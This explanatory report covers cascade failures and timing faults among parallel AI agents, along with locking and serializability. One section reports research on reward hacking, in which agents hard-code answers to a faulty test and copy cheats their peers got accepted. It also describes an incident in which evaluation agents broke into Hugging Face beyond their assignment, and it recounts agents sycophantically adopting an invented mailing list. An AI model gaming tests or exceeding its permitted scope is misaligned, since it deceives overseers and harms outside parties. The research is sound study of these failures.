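# Cascade failures among parallel AI agents, and locking protocols for shared state

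## What are parallel agents, shared state and cascade failures?

Parallel AI agents are language models that work at the same time, either on one job or on separate jobs that use the same files, databases or running services. A cascade failure happens when one fault spreads from agent to agent until it ruins the whole job. A group can also fail when every agent acts correctly but their actions happen in an unlucky order. Engineers faced this problem in databases decades ago and addressed it with locking protocols, which are rules that let only one program use a resource at a time. Developers are now adapting those rules to language models, which work far more slowly than database programs and follow instructions less reliably.

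### An agent, its context and its harness

A language model on its own only produces text. To turn it into an agent, a developer gives it a goal and some tools and runs it in a loop. The model writes a request to use a tool (a tool call), ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result as text, and the model continues from there. Journal du Net's *Agents de code*, a French report from November 2026 on advice from OpenAI's staff, describes coding agents as nothing more than language models in a loop. Every tool call passes through the software around the model, called the harness, so a developer can enforce rules there, for example by blocking any change to a protected file.

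A model reasons from its context, which contains the user's instructions, the model's own earlier output and the result of each tool call. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the context of current agents as append-only, so each step adds text at the end and leaves the earlier text alone. (Long sessions outgrow the limit on a model's context, and the harness then replaces older text with an automatic summary.) A value stays in the context as it was when the agent read it. If the file changes later, the agent keeps reasoning from the old text until it reads the file again or the harness sends it a notice.

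Suppose a coding agent is asked to add a discount rule to a file called billing.py. At 10:00 it calls a tool to read the file, and the harness copies the text into the context within milliseconds. For the next two minutes, the model generates text about possible designs and drafts the new code. At 10:02 it calls a tool to write the file back, and the harness saves the new version within milliseconds.

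An agent with the file to itself runs no risk in those two minutes. But if a second agent fixes a bug in billing.py at 10:01, the first agent's context still holds the 10:00 text, and its save at 10:02 overwrites the fix. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many multi-agent failures should be treated as problems of timing, and they call the mismatch between slow thinking and fast tools a "temporal asymmetry". If the save takes ten milliseconds, the thinking lasts 12,000 times as long, and other agents can change the file at any point during that time.

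### Why builders run agents in parallel

The most obvious reason to run agents in parallel is to save time. A model generates text in sequence, so one agent must work through ten independent tasks in turn, while ten agents can start them all at once. Splitting up the work also helps with limited context. OpenAI's *Subagents*, a guide to its coding tool Codex, explains that test logs and exploration notes bury useful information in a long session and make the model less reliable. Codex can hand that noisy work to subagents, which are helper agents with their own contexts, and take back only their summaries.

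Some developers also use parallel agents to try a variety of approaches. According to Journal du Net, OpenAI set several teams of agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and told them to use radically different methods. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents took part and solved the problem within days. It also reports that OpenAI now trains some of its models alongside other agents and gives them tools for messaging each other.

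*Parallel subagents*, a set of UT Austin course slides from autumn 2026, details a more ordinary engineering job, Anthropic's compiler experiment. Sixteen agents worked for two weeks and produced a C compiler of roughly 100,000 lines that could build the Linux kernel on three kinds of processor. The experiment cost less than $20,000. The compiler generated less efficient code than GCC, the standard free compiler, did even with its optimizations switched off.

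By late 2026, running agents in parallel was a standard feature of coding products. Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel*, from the Claude Code manual, describes four ways to do this, from subagents inside one session to "agent teams" whose members message each other and can work from a common task list. Agent teams were still experimental in September and off by default. Cursor's *3.0 · Changelog* describes a new interface that runs many agents across several code repositories, on the user's own machine or in the cloud. In *GitHub Copilot app for Beginners*, Cinnamon (2026) teaches newcomers to run several agents at once. Cognition launched Devin Bots in November; each Bot divides a project among a team of coding agents and manages them for days or weeks. Shao (2026), in *Cognition launches Devin Bots, a persistent software development agent*, names OpenAI's Dots and Anthropic's Duet as rivals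 to Devin Bots.

By mid-October, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran at least four agents at once, and over 10% ran at least sixteen, according to a Russian news summary of the company's figures, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Agents did 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day, up from 0.5. That is over 45 hours of work every 24 hours, more than a single agent could do. At list prices, the median researcher's agents cost $2,400 a day in October, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

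Parallel work is expensive even when it goes well. The UT Austin slides reproduce Anthropic's estimate that a multi-agent system uses about fifteen times as many tokens (the units of text that model providers charge for) as an ordinary chat, while a single agent uses about four times as many. But Anthropic's multi-agent system beat a single agent by 90.2% on an internal test of broad research questions. OpenAI's staff advise starting everyday work with one agent and keeping teams for the hardest problems. The Codex guide recommends parallel agents for tasks that mostly involve reading, such as exploration and summarizing, and warns that agents editing code at the same time can create conflicts.

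### Shared state, and three ways to act on it

Shared state is anything that more than one agent can read or change, such as a file, a database row or a running web service. Yang and colleagues count something as shared if other agents can alter it directly. By that test, an agent's mailbox is shared because other agents put messages into it, but the agent's context is not, since only its own steps add to it.

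Parallel agents can still share state when each has its own copy of the code. Anthropic's "Projects" feature, which the German site ifun.de described in *Claude Code* in September 2026, gives each parallel session a separate copy. The sessions still share one project memory, and overlapping edits conflict when someone merges the copies.

Agents act on shared state in three ways:

- A read returns a value and changes nothing. An agent opens a settings file and finds that the timeout is 20 seconds.
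- A write changes the state. In its simplest form it ignores whatever was there before: the agent sets the timeout to 30 seconds, and the result is 30 whether the old value was 20 or 200.
- A read-modify-write computes the new value from the old one. Appending a name to a list of reviewers is an example, and so is raising the timeout by ten seconds.

Lyu and colleagues distinguish a simple overwrite from a read-modify-write by asking what happens if the same action runs twice. Repeating an action that sets a timeout to 30 does no harm, but repeating one that appends a reviewer to a list leaves the name there twice.

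A read-modify-write can be hard to spot from outside. Some tools append to a list in a single call, which reads and writes within milliseconds. The agent that added a discount rule to billing.py instead read the whole file, thought for two minutes and saved a whole new file. This was also a read-modify-write, but the last step looks like a simple overwrite in the harness's log, and the call doesn't record that the new text was based on the old.

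According to the UT Austin slides, two tasks conflict if either one writes something that the other reads or writes. Agents that only read therefore can't conflict. Agents can still conflict when their output files are different. In the slides' example, one task writes the file that defines a program's interface while another reads that file to write tests for it. The tests may then describe an interface that no longer exists.

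### When is a parallel run correct?

Suppose a shared counter stands at 10, and two agents, A and B, must each add one to it. Each agent reads the counter, adds one to the value it read and writes the result.

| Step | A first, then B | A bad interleaving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A reads 10 | A reads 10 |
| 2 | A writes 11 | B reads 10 |
| 3 | B reads 11 | A writes 11 |
| 4 | B writes 12 | B writes 11 |
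| Counter at the end | 12 | 11 |

An interleaving is any ordering of the two agents' steps that keeps each agent's own steps in sequence. With two steps each, there are six interleavings. In two of them, one agent finishes before the other starts, and the counter ends at 12 whichever goes first. In the other four, both agents read 10 before either has written, and the counter ends at 11 even though each agent did its arithmetic correctly.

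A parallel run is serializable if running the agents one after another in some order could have produced the same result. The run that leaves the counter at 11 is not serializable, since both serial orders give 12. Database theorists developed the idea for transactions, which are groups of reads and writes that belong together. Lyu and colleagues apply it to agents with two requirements. Each agent must read what it would have read at its place in the serial order, and the final shared state must match the one that order would have produced. That run fails both requirements, because one of the agents should have read 11 and the counter should have ended at 12.

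The definition allows any order. If a counter starts at 10, A adds one and B doubles it, the result is 22 when A goes first and 21 when B does, and both are serializable. Results of 11 and 20 are not, because each is missing one agent's update. A team that needs 22 has to ensure for itself that A goes first.

The definition allows overlap. If A and B had been adding to two different counters, all six arrangements would have given the correct result, and the agents could have worked in parallel the whole time. A method can therefore keep most of the work parallel and force an order only on the steps that need one. In this report, "serialization" means putting actions in order, though programmers also use the word for converting data into text for storage or transmission.

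### Two failures that look alike

The counter can also go wrong in another way. Suppose A misreads its instructions and writes 15. B then reads 15, correctly adds one and writes 16, and a third agent copies 16 into a report. The agents took turns, so the run is serializable, but the report is still wrong. This is a small cascade failure, in which one agent produced a wrong result and the others adopted it because they had no reason to doubt it.

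In the run that ended at 11, by contrast, the interleaving alone produced the wrong outcome. A's transcript contains a correct reading and a correct sum, and B's looks just as good. An investigator would see the fault only by lining up the two transcripts by time. Yang and colleagues argue that people often blame such failures on poor communication between agents when the real cause is uncontrolled access to shared state. Their position paper supports this largely by reinterpreting failures that other researchers had recorded under other names. The distinction still matters in practice, because a lock (a marker that gives one agent sole use of a resource for a while) would have prevented the error in the run that ended at 11 but not A's 15.

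An interleaving failure can also start a cascade. Suppose the counter records how many servers need a security patch, and a bad interleaving leaves it at 11 when the true number is 12. A third agent reads 11, patches 11 servers and reports the job complete. A fourth agent relies on that report and reopens the network with one server still unpatched.

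## How does one agent's mistake spread to the others?

A mistake spreads when one agent's output enters another agent's context and the second agent builds on it without checking. In the patching example, the agent that reopened the network had read a report that the job was complete and had no reason to count the servers again. A public experiment in 2025 produced a real case that is easy to follow.

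### A mailing list that never existed

In the AI Village, an experiment run by AI Digest, agents from several AI companies share a group chat and a file system, and each has its own computer, email account and lasting memory. In mid-2025, four of the agents were organizing an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, made up a mailing list of 93 people.

According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, o3 then told Claude Sonnet to look up the list, and Sonnet took this as an instruction to create an empty file called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93". In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) explain that every agent that came across the file took it as proof that the list was real. Claude Opus tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox. The four agents searched for four days, although humans repeatedly told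 them there was nothing to find. Each agent lost more than eight hours before a human ended the search.

The claim looked better supported at each step. It began as something o3 made up, then became an instruction, and then a file with a precise name. An agent checking on the third day could find the file and a long chat history that agreed with it, but both were based on what o3 had made up.

### Why the receiving agent accepts the error

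A message from another agent reaches a model as more text in its context. Reid and colleagues point out that developers generally don't train models to question the authority behind a prompt, so an agent tends to treat the messages it receives as legitimate and use them as premises. If one of those messages contains a mistake, the agent can reason flawlessly from it and still reach a wrong conclusion.

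Gaps are also easy to miss in free text. In an example from the same report, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to Sydney, and the chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in a sentence that doesn't name a departure city. The booking agent assumes that the traveler is an executive leaving from head office, which nothing in the sentence contradicts, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport.

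The origin of a claim can also disappear. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* observes that within one session, an agent can often catch a mismatch by checking its action log. After enough summaries, though, only the conclusion is left, and the next agent takes it as given. A note that "no folder contains the list" could shrink to "the list is missing", which implies that a list existed.

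Agents also tend to agree with each other. AI Digest's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* attributes the spread of the mailing-list error to "sycophantic agreement". Developers train models to be agreeable to users, and Reid and colleagues argue that in a group, this habit makes each agent more likely to adopt what the others seem to think. Each agent that agrees makes the consensus look stronger to the next.

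A second opinion helps less than it seems to when the agents share blind spots. Reid and colleagues cite a test of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random picks among three wrong options would match only a third of the time. Copies of a single model probably overlap even more, so a reviewer running on the same model as the author is a weak check. Mixing models is only a partial remedy, since the error in the AI Village spread even though its four agents included models from two companies.

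Finally, agents often check only that they have done their own piece, and no agent checks the work against the overall goal. The AI Village agents were supposed to organize an event, but they spent four days searching for a list, which did nothing to advance it. Reid and colleagues also describe Barrak's study of a three-agent pipeline with a planner, an executor and a critic. In that study, a flawed plan in the first step was the strongest predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors they received.

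### A model of the spread

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, treat a false claim as something contagious and follow it through a team that works in rounds. In their model, an agent has adopted the claim if its output states the claim or depends on it. Mentioning the claim in order to reject it doesn't count. The chance that agent i has adopted the claim changes from one round to the next as follows:

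s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ) s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) [1 − ∏(1 − β a_ij s_j(t))]

- s_i(t) is the probability that agent i holds the claim in round t, and s_j(t) is the same probability for agent j.
- a_ij is 1 if agent i reads agent j's output and 0 if it does not. The grid of all these ones and zeros is the matrix A.
- β is the probability that an agent adopts the claim after reading one colleague that holds it.
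- δ is the rate at which agents drop the claim each round, whether through self-correction, an outside check or forgetting.
- ∏ means that the terms for all the colleagues j that agent i reads are multiplied together.

The first part of the equation covers an agent that already holds the claim and keeps it, and the second part covers an agent that doesn't hold it yet. Colleague j passes the claim on with probability β a_ij s_j(t), so the probability that j doesn't is 1 − β a_ij s_j(t). If the colleagues influence the agent independently, the product of these second probabilities is the probability that no colleague passes the claim on, and one minus that product is the probability that at least one does. For example, if β is 0.5 and an agent reads two colleagues that both hold the claim, it adopts the claim with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

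In a group of five agents that all read each other, with β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025, one agent starts out holding a mistaken claim. After one round, that agent still holds the claim with probability 0.975. Each of the other four has read one mistaken agent, so each holds the claim with probability 0.37. The average probability across the five agents is (0.975 + 4 × 0.37) / 5, or about 0.49.

In the second round, the four agents also influence each other. The chance that none of an agent's four colleagues passes the claim on to it is (1 − 0.37 × 0.975) × (1 − 0.37 × 0.37)³, or about 0.41. An agent that has not yet adopted the claim therefore does so with probability 0.59.

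| Round | The agent that made the mistake | Each of the other four | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

### When does a small error grow?

Xie and colleagues derive a shortcut for the early stage, when every s_i(t) is still close to zero. Two simplifications are then safe. The factor (1 − s_i(t)) is almost 1, so it can go. The bracket also becomes a plain sum. For two colleagues with small chances x and y of passing on the claim, 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y) equals x + y − xy, and xy is negligible. The equation becomes:

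s_i(t+1) ≈ (1 − δ) s_i(t) + β × (the sum of a_ij s_j(t) over all colleagues j)

For the whole team at once, this is s(t+1) ≈ [(1 − δ)I + βA] s(t), where s(t) is the list of all the agents' probabilities and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a list unchanged. Applying the same matrix round after round eventually multiplies the list by a fixed factor each time. That factor is (1 − δ) + βρ(A). Here ρ(A) is the spectral radius of A, meaning the size of its largest eigenvalue. The error grows if the factor is above 1, which happens when

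βρ(A) > δ

With five agents that all read each other, ρ(A) is 4, and the factor is 0.975 + 0.37 × 4 = 2.455. Multiplying the starting average of 0.20 by 2.455 gives 0.49, as in the table. Multiplying again gives 1.21, which is impossible for a probability. The shortcut can be used to predict whether an error will spread rather than die out, but calculating how far it spreads requires the full equation.

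To estimate β and δ, Xie and colleagues ran teams of five agents for five rounds, with 20 trials for each layout. They gave one agent a random codeword and counted another agent as having adopted it once that agent's output contained the exact codeword. The last column below follows from the layouts.

| Layout | Who reads whom | β | δ | Final coverage | ρ(A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | A central agent and four others read each other; the four do not | 0.67 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 2 |
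| Chain | Each agent reads the one before it | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0.920 | 0 |
| Layered | A chain in which each link also runs backward with a 30% chance | 0.85 | 0.020 | 0.823 | 0 to 1.73, depending on the draw |
| Mesh | Every agent reads every other | 0.37 | 0.025 | 0.982 | 4 |

Final coverage is the average share of agents that carried the codeword at the end. The mesh has by far the lowest β but almost complete coverage, because each agent is exposed four times per round. Once all the other agents carry the codeword, an agent has an 84% chance (1 − 0.63⁴) of picking it up each round.

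The fitted curves track the measurements closely, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because each curve had only four data points and the researchers could adjust two numbers to fit them. The agents also had no reason to reject a codeword, since it is neither true nor false, which may explain why δ came out near zero. When Xie and colleagues fitted the same equation to logs in which agents passed along realistic false claims, it was typically off by about 17 percentage points.

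### The chain breaks the rule

In the experiment, the codeword reached 92% of the agents in a one-way chain, even though an error should fade there under the growth condition. This is because ρ(A) is zero in a one-way chain, which is below the δ of 0.005.

When the full equation is run with the chain's fitted values and one mistaken agent at the front, average adoption rises from 0.20 to 0.38 after one round, 0.57 after two and 0.93 after four. The error moves about one agent further each round. It has a 0.92 probability of passing from each agent to the next, so it has a 72% chance of reaching the fifth and last agent on its first pass.

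The condition is effectively a test for feedback, because the spectral radius ρ(A) is above zero only if an agent's output can return to it through other agents, allowing an error to reinforce itself. A pipeline without such a loop has ρ(A) = 0 and counts as safe under the condition, however readily its agents accept errors. One backward link raises ρ(A) to 1. Yet the layered teams, which probably had at least one such link, ended with lower coverage than the plain chain. For a one-way pipeline, it makes more sense to multiply by β once for each hop, or to run the full equation.

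Xie and colleagues do not discuss this case. They warn that their risk measure, the ratio βρ(A)/δ, becomes unstable when δ is close to zero, and they recommend checking the inequality instead, but the inequality gives the wrong answer for a chain. They also call the measure a theoretical heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk. Their fitting method partly hides the problem because it starts every agent at the average share observed in the first round, when the real error started with one agent. The 0.92 is therefore the value that best reproduces the curve, not a direct count of successful handoffs.

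The same paper also reports a more realistic test that doesn't rely on the equation. It used teams of agents built with six popular multi-agent frameworks, and the false claim was a plausible but outdated notice about moving a data source. In five of the six frameworks, every agent came to rely on the notice. In the sixth, where the agents worked in a chain, 89% did. Several of these teams included an agent whose job was to review the others' work.

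In both frameworks with a star layout, a false claim held by the coordinating agent reached the whole team. When an ordinary worker held it, the infection rate was only 9.7% in one framework and 15.9% in the other. The later a correction came, the more rounds of work already relied on the false claim.

### When later agents correct the error

Errors can also shrink as they pass from one model to the next. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, June 2026) tested chains of two or three models on ten topics, from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire. Each model received the original question and all the earlier answers, then wrote its own. The researchers ran each chain length 250 times, which produced 1,250 answers. They split each answer into single factual claims and scored them using both reference facts and a language model's judgment. A score of 0 means every claim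 had support, and higher scores mean more hallucination (fluent but unsupported output).

In the three-model chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last. In the two-model chains it fell from 0.413 to 0.345. From one model to the next, 35.2% of the claims the researchers tracked were corrected and 19.4% were weakened. Another 21.3% stayed equally wrong, and 7.3% got worse.

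This correction lowered factual accuracy in the three-model chains from 0.789 to 0.769, partly because the models deleted 11.4% of the claims and wrongly changed another 3.8% that had been right. Deleting a claim can lower the hallucination score without making the answer more informative.

It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the chain, because the published averages imply that GPT-5.3 always went first in the main runs, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third. The score could have fallen simply because LLaMA hallucinates less on these questions. A comparison of six orders helps separate the two explanations. Chains that ended with GPT-5.3 finished at 0.326 and 0.338, well below the 0.418 it averaged when it went first, so reading earlier answers probably helped. Chains that ended with LLaMA finished lower still, at 0.263 and 0.271. The paper also announces chains of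 five and seven agents but gives no results for them.

These chains may have improved while the AI Village got stuck because the errors were of different kinds. Every model in this study had learned about photosynthesis in training and could compare an earlier answer with what it knew. None of the AI Village agents had independent knowledge of o3's contacts. If this explanation is right, errors about the job itself, such as what a file contains or whether another agent has finished, should spread more easily than errors about general knowledge. Parallel agents exchange a great deal of information about the job.

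### Habits spread as well as facts

The mailing list case involved a false statement, but agents can also copy each other's ways of working. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded.

Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions banned workarounds and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. A cheating agent wrote code that recognized the faulty test and returned the expected wrong answer. Agents in teams could open a shared record of their teammates' code from the previous round, usually labeled "accepted" or "rejected".

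OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna agents cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. In teams, 94% of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Vaid then controlled what the record contained. With no cheat in the record, gpt-5.6-luna cheated 44% of the time, and adding one accepted cheat raised that to 96%. The same change took gpt-4.1 from 9% to 86% and gpt-5.6-terra from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

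The 44% starting rate of cheating probably comes from one sentence in the instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Among agents with no teammates' work to copy, 30 of 68 cheated when the instructions included that sentence, and 4 of 68 cheated when they didn't. Agents in a team can therefore start cheating without a teammate's example to follow.

Vaid considers two reasons why agents copy a cheat. The "accepted" label may act as permission, and the code itself shows a method that works when every honest solution has failed. The experiments support both. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated anyway, so rejecting bad work is not enough if other agents can still read it.

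Cheating also carried over to new work, though mostly within the same context. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem that started with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference was much smaller, at 39% compared with 32%.

Vaid built networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and let every agent see the code of six neighbors, without any labels. In networks where the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Some of this cheating was probably not copied, since in a separate experiment 14% of agents cheated after watching six honest teammates fail. The cheating did not carry over when the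 networks moved on to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

In most of these experiments Vaid planted the first cheat, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The results are therefore much better evidence of how a bad habit spreads than of how often one would start in ordinary work.

Something similar may have happened outside the laboratory in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. Redwood Research quotes one agent that recognized the attack was outside its assignment but continued, reasoning "task impossible, peers doing it." Redwood suggests that training models to work as subagents may teach them to copy their peers and go along with their requests. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* is more cautious about the peers' influence, because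 the agents probably wouldn't have found the message board they used unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Their peers' example may only have helped to justify what they were doing. Vaid's controlled experiments avoid this problem because Vaid decided which agents would see a cheat.

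## How can the team fail when no agent makes a mistake?

The invented mailing list and the copied cheats each began with an agent doing something wrong. The counter that ended at 11 went wrong only because of the order of the agents' steps. Stale reads, lost updates and late corrections are three ways the order of steps can cause a failure.

### Stale reads

In a stale read, an agent acts on a value that another agent has changed since it was read. Yang and colleagues give the example of two coding agents on one project. Agent A is writing a new feature in main.py that calls f_A, a function in utils.py. Agent B is tidying utils.py and renames f_A to func_A. The clock times below are invented, and so is B's search for code that calls the function, which a careful agent would do before renaming it.

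| Time | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Reads utils.py and finds f_A | |
| 10:01 | Works out the new feature | Searches the project for code that calls f_A and finds none |
| 10:02 | Still working it out | Renames f_A to func_A |
| 10:03 | Saves main.py, which calls f_A | |

The program now fails because main.py calls a function that no longer exists. Yet f_A did exist when A looked, and nothing called it when B looked. The agents also saved different files, so a tool that merges edits line by line finds no conflict.

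A missing function at least produces an error message. In another of Yang and colleagues' examples, A reads a settings file and writes a program that connects to the network addresses listed there, while B updates those addresses for new infrastructure. If the old machines are still running, A's program may appear to work for weeks while connecting to the wrong machines.

Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, give an exact definition. Suppose an agent reads a resource R at step i and gets the result o_i. At a later step j, that result is stale if

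o_i ∈ C_j and o_i ≠ read_j(R)

Here C_j is the agent's context at step j, and read_j(R) is what the agent would get by reading R again at that step. A result is stale if it is still in the context but no longer matches the source. It does no harm until the agent relies on it. In Liu and colleagues' example, an agent reads that a shop ships orders of 100 or more for free. Someone then lowers the threshold to 50 in the settings file. When asked whether an order of 60 ships free, the agent relies on the old threshold and wrongly answers no.

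Liu and colleagues also tested how often models recover by themselves. They took 40 questions, each with a folder of documents that held the answer, and altered one or more of the facts. As soon as the agent had read an altered passage, the test software restored the original text without telling the agent, which could reread the file at any time. Claude Sonnet 5 answered 20 of the 40 questions correctly, GLM 5.2 answered 15 and DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 24. All three models answered all 40 correctly when the documents were correct from the start.

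These numbers may make the models look better than they are. The questions came from HotpotQA, a set built on Wikipedia articles, so a model could sometimes have recalled the true fact from training. It could not do that for a private project's settings. The test also forced a change in every run, right after the agent had read the data, so it measures what agents do with a stale read but not how often they encounter one.

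### Lost updates

In a lost update, one agent's save silently erases another's. This happened when the discount rule overwrote a bug fix in billing.py. Yang and colleagues describe another example in utils.py, where agent A speeds up one function while agent B repairs a different one.

| Time | Agent A | Agent B | utils.py afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Reads the file | Reads the file | Slow function, bug |
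| 10:02 | | Saves the file with the bug repaired | Slow function, no bug |
| 10:03 | Saves the file with the faster function | | Fast function, bug |

The two edits were compatible, and a programmer could have combined them in a minute. B may have tested the repair at 10:02 and correctly reported that it worked. Neither agent got an error message, and the bug returned in a file that both treated as finished.

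The lost update begins with a stale read, since A's copy went out of date at 10:02. It erases B's work and leaves A's intact, whereas A's call to the renamed function broke A's own new work.

### Corrections that arrive too late

Messages can go stale as well. Yang and colleagues describe a team in which one agent announces a plan, a second sends a correction, and a third starts on the original plan before the correction reaches it. Suppose the job is to move a customer database:

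| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | Agent A posts the plan: move the database to server 2 |
| 10:01 | Agent C reads the channel and starts the move |
| 10:02 | Agent B, who has checked the maintenance calendar, posts a correction: server 2 closes next week, use server 3 |
| 10:04 | C finishes the move to server 2 and stops |

At 10:01, C had read everything in the channel, and B had not yet posted the correction. To anyone who reads the channel afterwards, though, C appears to have ignored it. Checking again before finishing would have been prudent and would have made C less likely to miss a correction, but B could always post one a second after the last check.

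According to Yang and colleagues, an agent in a game world such as Minecraft may act on a message about the state of the world after a teammate's action has made the message false.

### A bad image in a live cluster

Lyu and colleagues recorded this kind of failure on a running Kubernetes system. Kubernetes is software that runs programs across a group of computers called a cluster. Each program starts from an image, a packaged copy of its code. A deployment specifies which image Kubernetes should run and how many copies to keep running.

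A faulty update had left several deployments on the wrong image. Agent A had to find them all and restore the right one. Agent B had to prepare a "canary" for a service called geo. A canary is a trial deployment that takes a small share of live traffic before a full release. B had to read geo's current image and create a new deployment, geo-canary, with the same image and no running copies yet.

| Seconds | Action | What the agent now has in its context |
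|---|---|---|
| Before 4.5 | A lists the deployments | Three need repair: geo, profile and reservation |
| 4.5 | B reads geo's image | Geo's current image, which is the bad one |
| 6.1 | B creates geo-canary from that image | The canary matches geo |
| 8.2 | A restores the right image on its three deployments | Everything on the list is repaired |

Then A ran a closing check, which showed the canary, but A judged that a new deployment was outside the incident it had to fix. Both agents reported success. Geo was now on the right image, but its canary was on the bad one. With no copies running, the canary could not crash or raise an alarm. The fault would have surfaced only when the next release sent customers' traffic to the canary.

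Had A gone first, B would have copied the repaired image. Had B gone first, A's search would have found the canary as a fourth deployment on the wrong image. Each serial order ends with the canary on the right image, so the run was not serializable. It was quick, however. The two agents needed 31.8 seconds together, against 50.2 seconds one after the other. (When Lyu and colleagues replay the pair under another method, they put A's repair at 15.7 seconds instead of 8.2. The steps come in the same order.)

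Lyu and colleagues argue that no stronger model would have acted differently. That is hard to accept in full, because A could see the canary during its closing check and could have looked at its image. But a sharper agent would have caught the fault only because the timing was lucky. If B had read the image at 4.5 seconds and created the canary after A's closing check, A would have had nothing to notice.

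### Arrows and cycles

Comparing a run with every possible serial order is tedious, and with ten agents there are more than three million orders. Database theorists use a shortcut called a precedence graph, or conflict graph. It takes three steps:

1. Draw a point for each agent.
2. Find every pair of actions in which two agents touched the same thing and at least one of them wrote to it. Draw an arrow from the agent that acted first to the agent that acted second.
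3. Look for a cycle, meaning a path along the arrows that leads from an agent back to itself.

An arrow from A to B means that A has to come before B in the serial order, because swapping them could change what one of them reads or whose write survives. The agents can be ordered with every arrow pointing forward exactly when the graph has no cycle. Running them one at a time in that order gives the same result as the parallel run.

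In the Kubernetes case, A listed the deployments before B added one, which gives an arrow from A to B. B read geo's image before A changed it, which gives an arrow from B to A. A would therefore have to come both before and after B, which is impossible.

The arrow from A to B is easy to miss because B's canary did not exist when A made its list. But A was looking for every deployment on the wrong image, and the canary changed the results of that search. Creating something therefore counts as a write to any list or search that would have included it.

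The same test sorts the earlier examples:

| Run | Arrows | Cycle? |
|---|---|---|
| The counter that ended at 11 | A read it before B wrote (A → B); B read it before A wrote (B → A) | Yes |
| The lost bug repair | A read the file before B saved it (A → B); B read it before A saved it (B → A) | Yes |
| The renamed function | A read utils.py before B changed it (A → B); B searched main.py before A changed it (B → A) | Yes |
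| The late correction | B and C both read A's plan (A → B, A → C); C read the channel before B posted (C → B) | No |

The outcome of the late correction matches a serial order. If the agents run one at a time in the order A, C, B, then C moves the database to server 2 before B objects, just as it did in the parallel run. Yang and colleagues class late corrections as failures of isolation, meaning that the outcome matches no serial order. That classification is wrong in a case like this one, and making the agents take turns would not help by itself. The team needs a rule that C may not start until B has reviewed the plan.

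The renamed function example has a cycle only because B searched for callers. If B had renamed the function without searching, the only arrow would run from A to B, and running A and then B would also break the program. B's carelessness would then be the cause, and no locking protocol would prevent the failure.

Every run without a cycle is serializable, but the test also rules out the occasional serializable run that has one. Suppose A reads a timeout of 20 seconds, B sets it to 30, A sets it to 25, and C sets it to 40. A and B form a cycle, yet the run gives the same result as the serial order A, B, C, because in both, A reads 20 and the timeout ends at 40.

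A bigger practical difficulty is that the graph needs a record of what each agent read, and reads, unlike writes, often leave no trace in the shared state. Lyu and colleagues cite a system called S-Bus that reconstructs agents' reads from their web traffic. On a set of coding tasks, 74% of the reads never showed up in that traffic. Each missing read can leave an arrow out of the graph, so a faulty run can look clean.

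### A race that took down part of Amazon's cloud

On 19 and 20 October 2025, a bad interleaving between automated workers set off a cascade failure across Amazon's cloud business, AWS. The workers were ordinary programs, not language models. AWS describes what went wrong in its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*.

DynamoDB is a database service that many other Amazon services rely on. To reach it, a program looks up its name in DNS, the internet's address book, and gets back the numerical addresses of machines that can answer. Those machines change constantly, so Amazon automated the address records. A program called the DNS Planner writes plans that list the machines to use. Three independent copies of a second program, the DNS Enactor, apply the plans. Before it starts applying a plan, an Enactor checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied.

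On the night of the outage, the steps fell in this order:

1. One Enactor made its check and began applying its plan, but it met unusually long delays and had to keep retrying.
2. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them everywhere.
3. The second Enactor started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
4. The first Enactor finally reached DynamoDB's main address record for Northern Virginia and overwrote the newer plan with its old one.
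5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now the plan in use. The address record was left empty.

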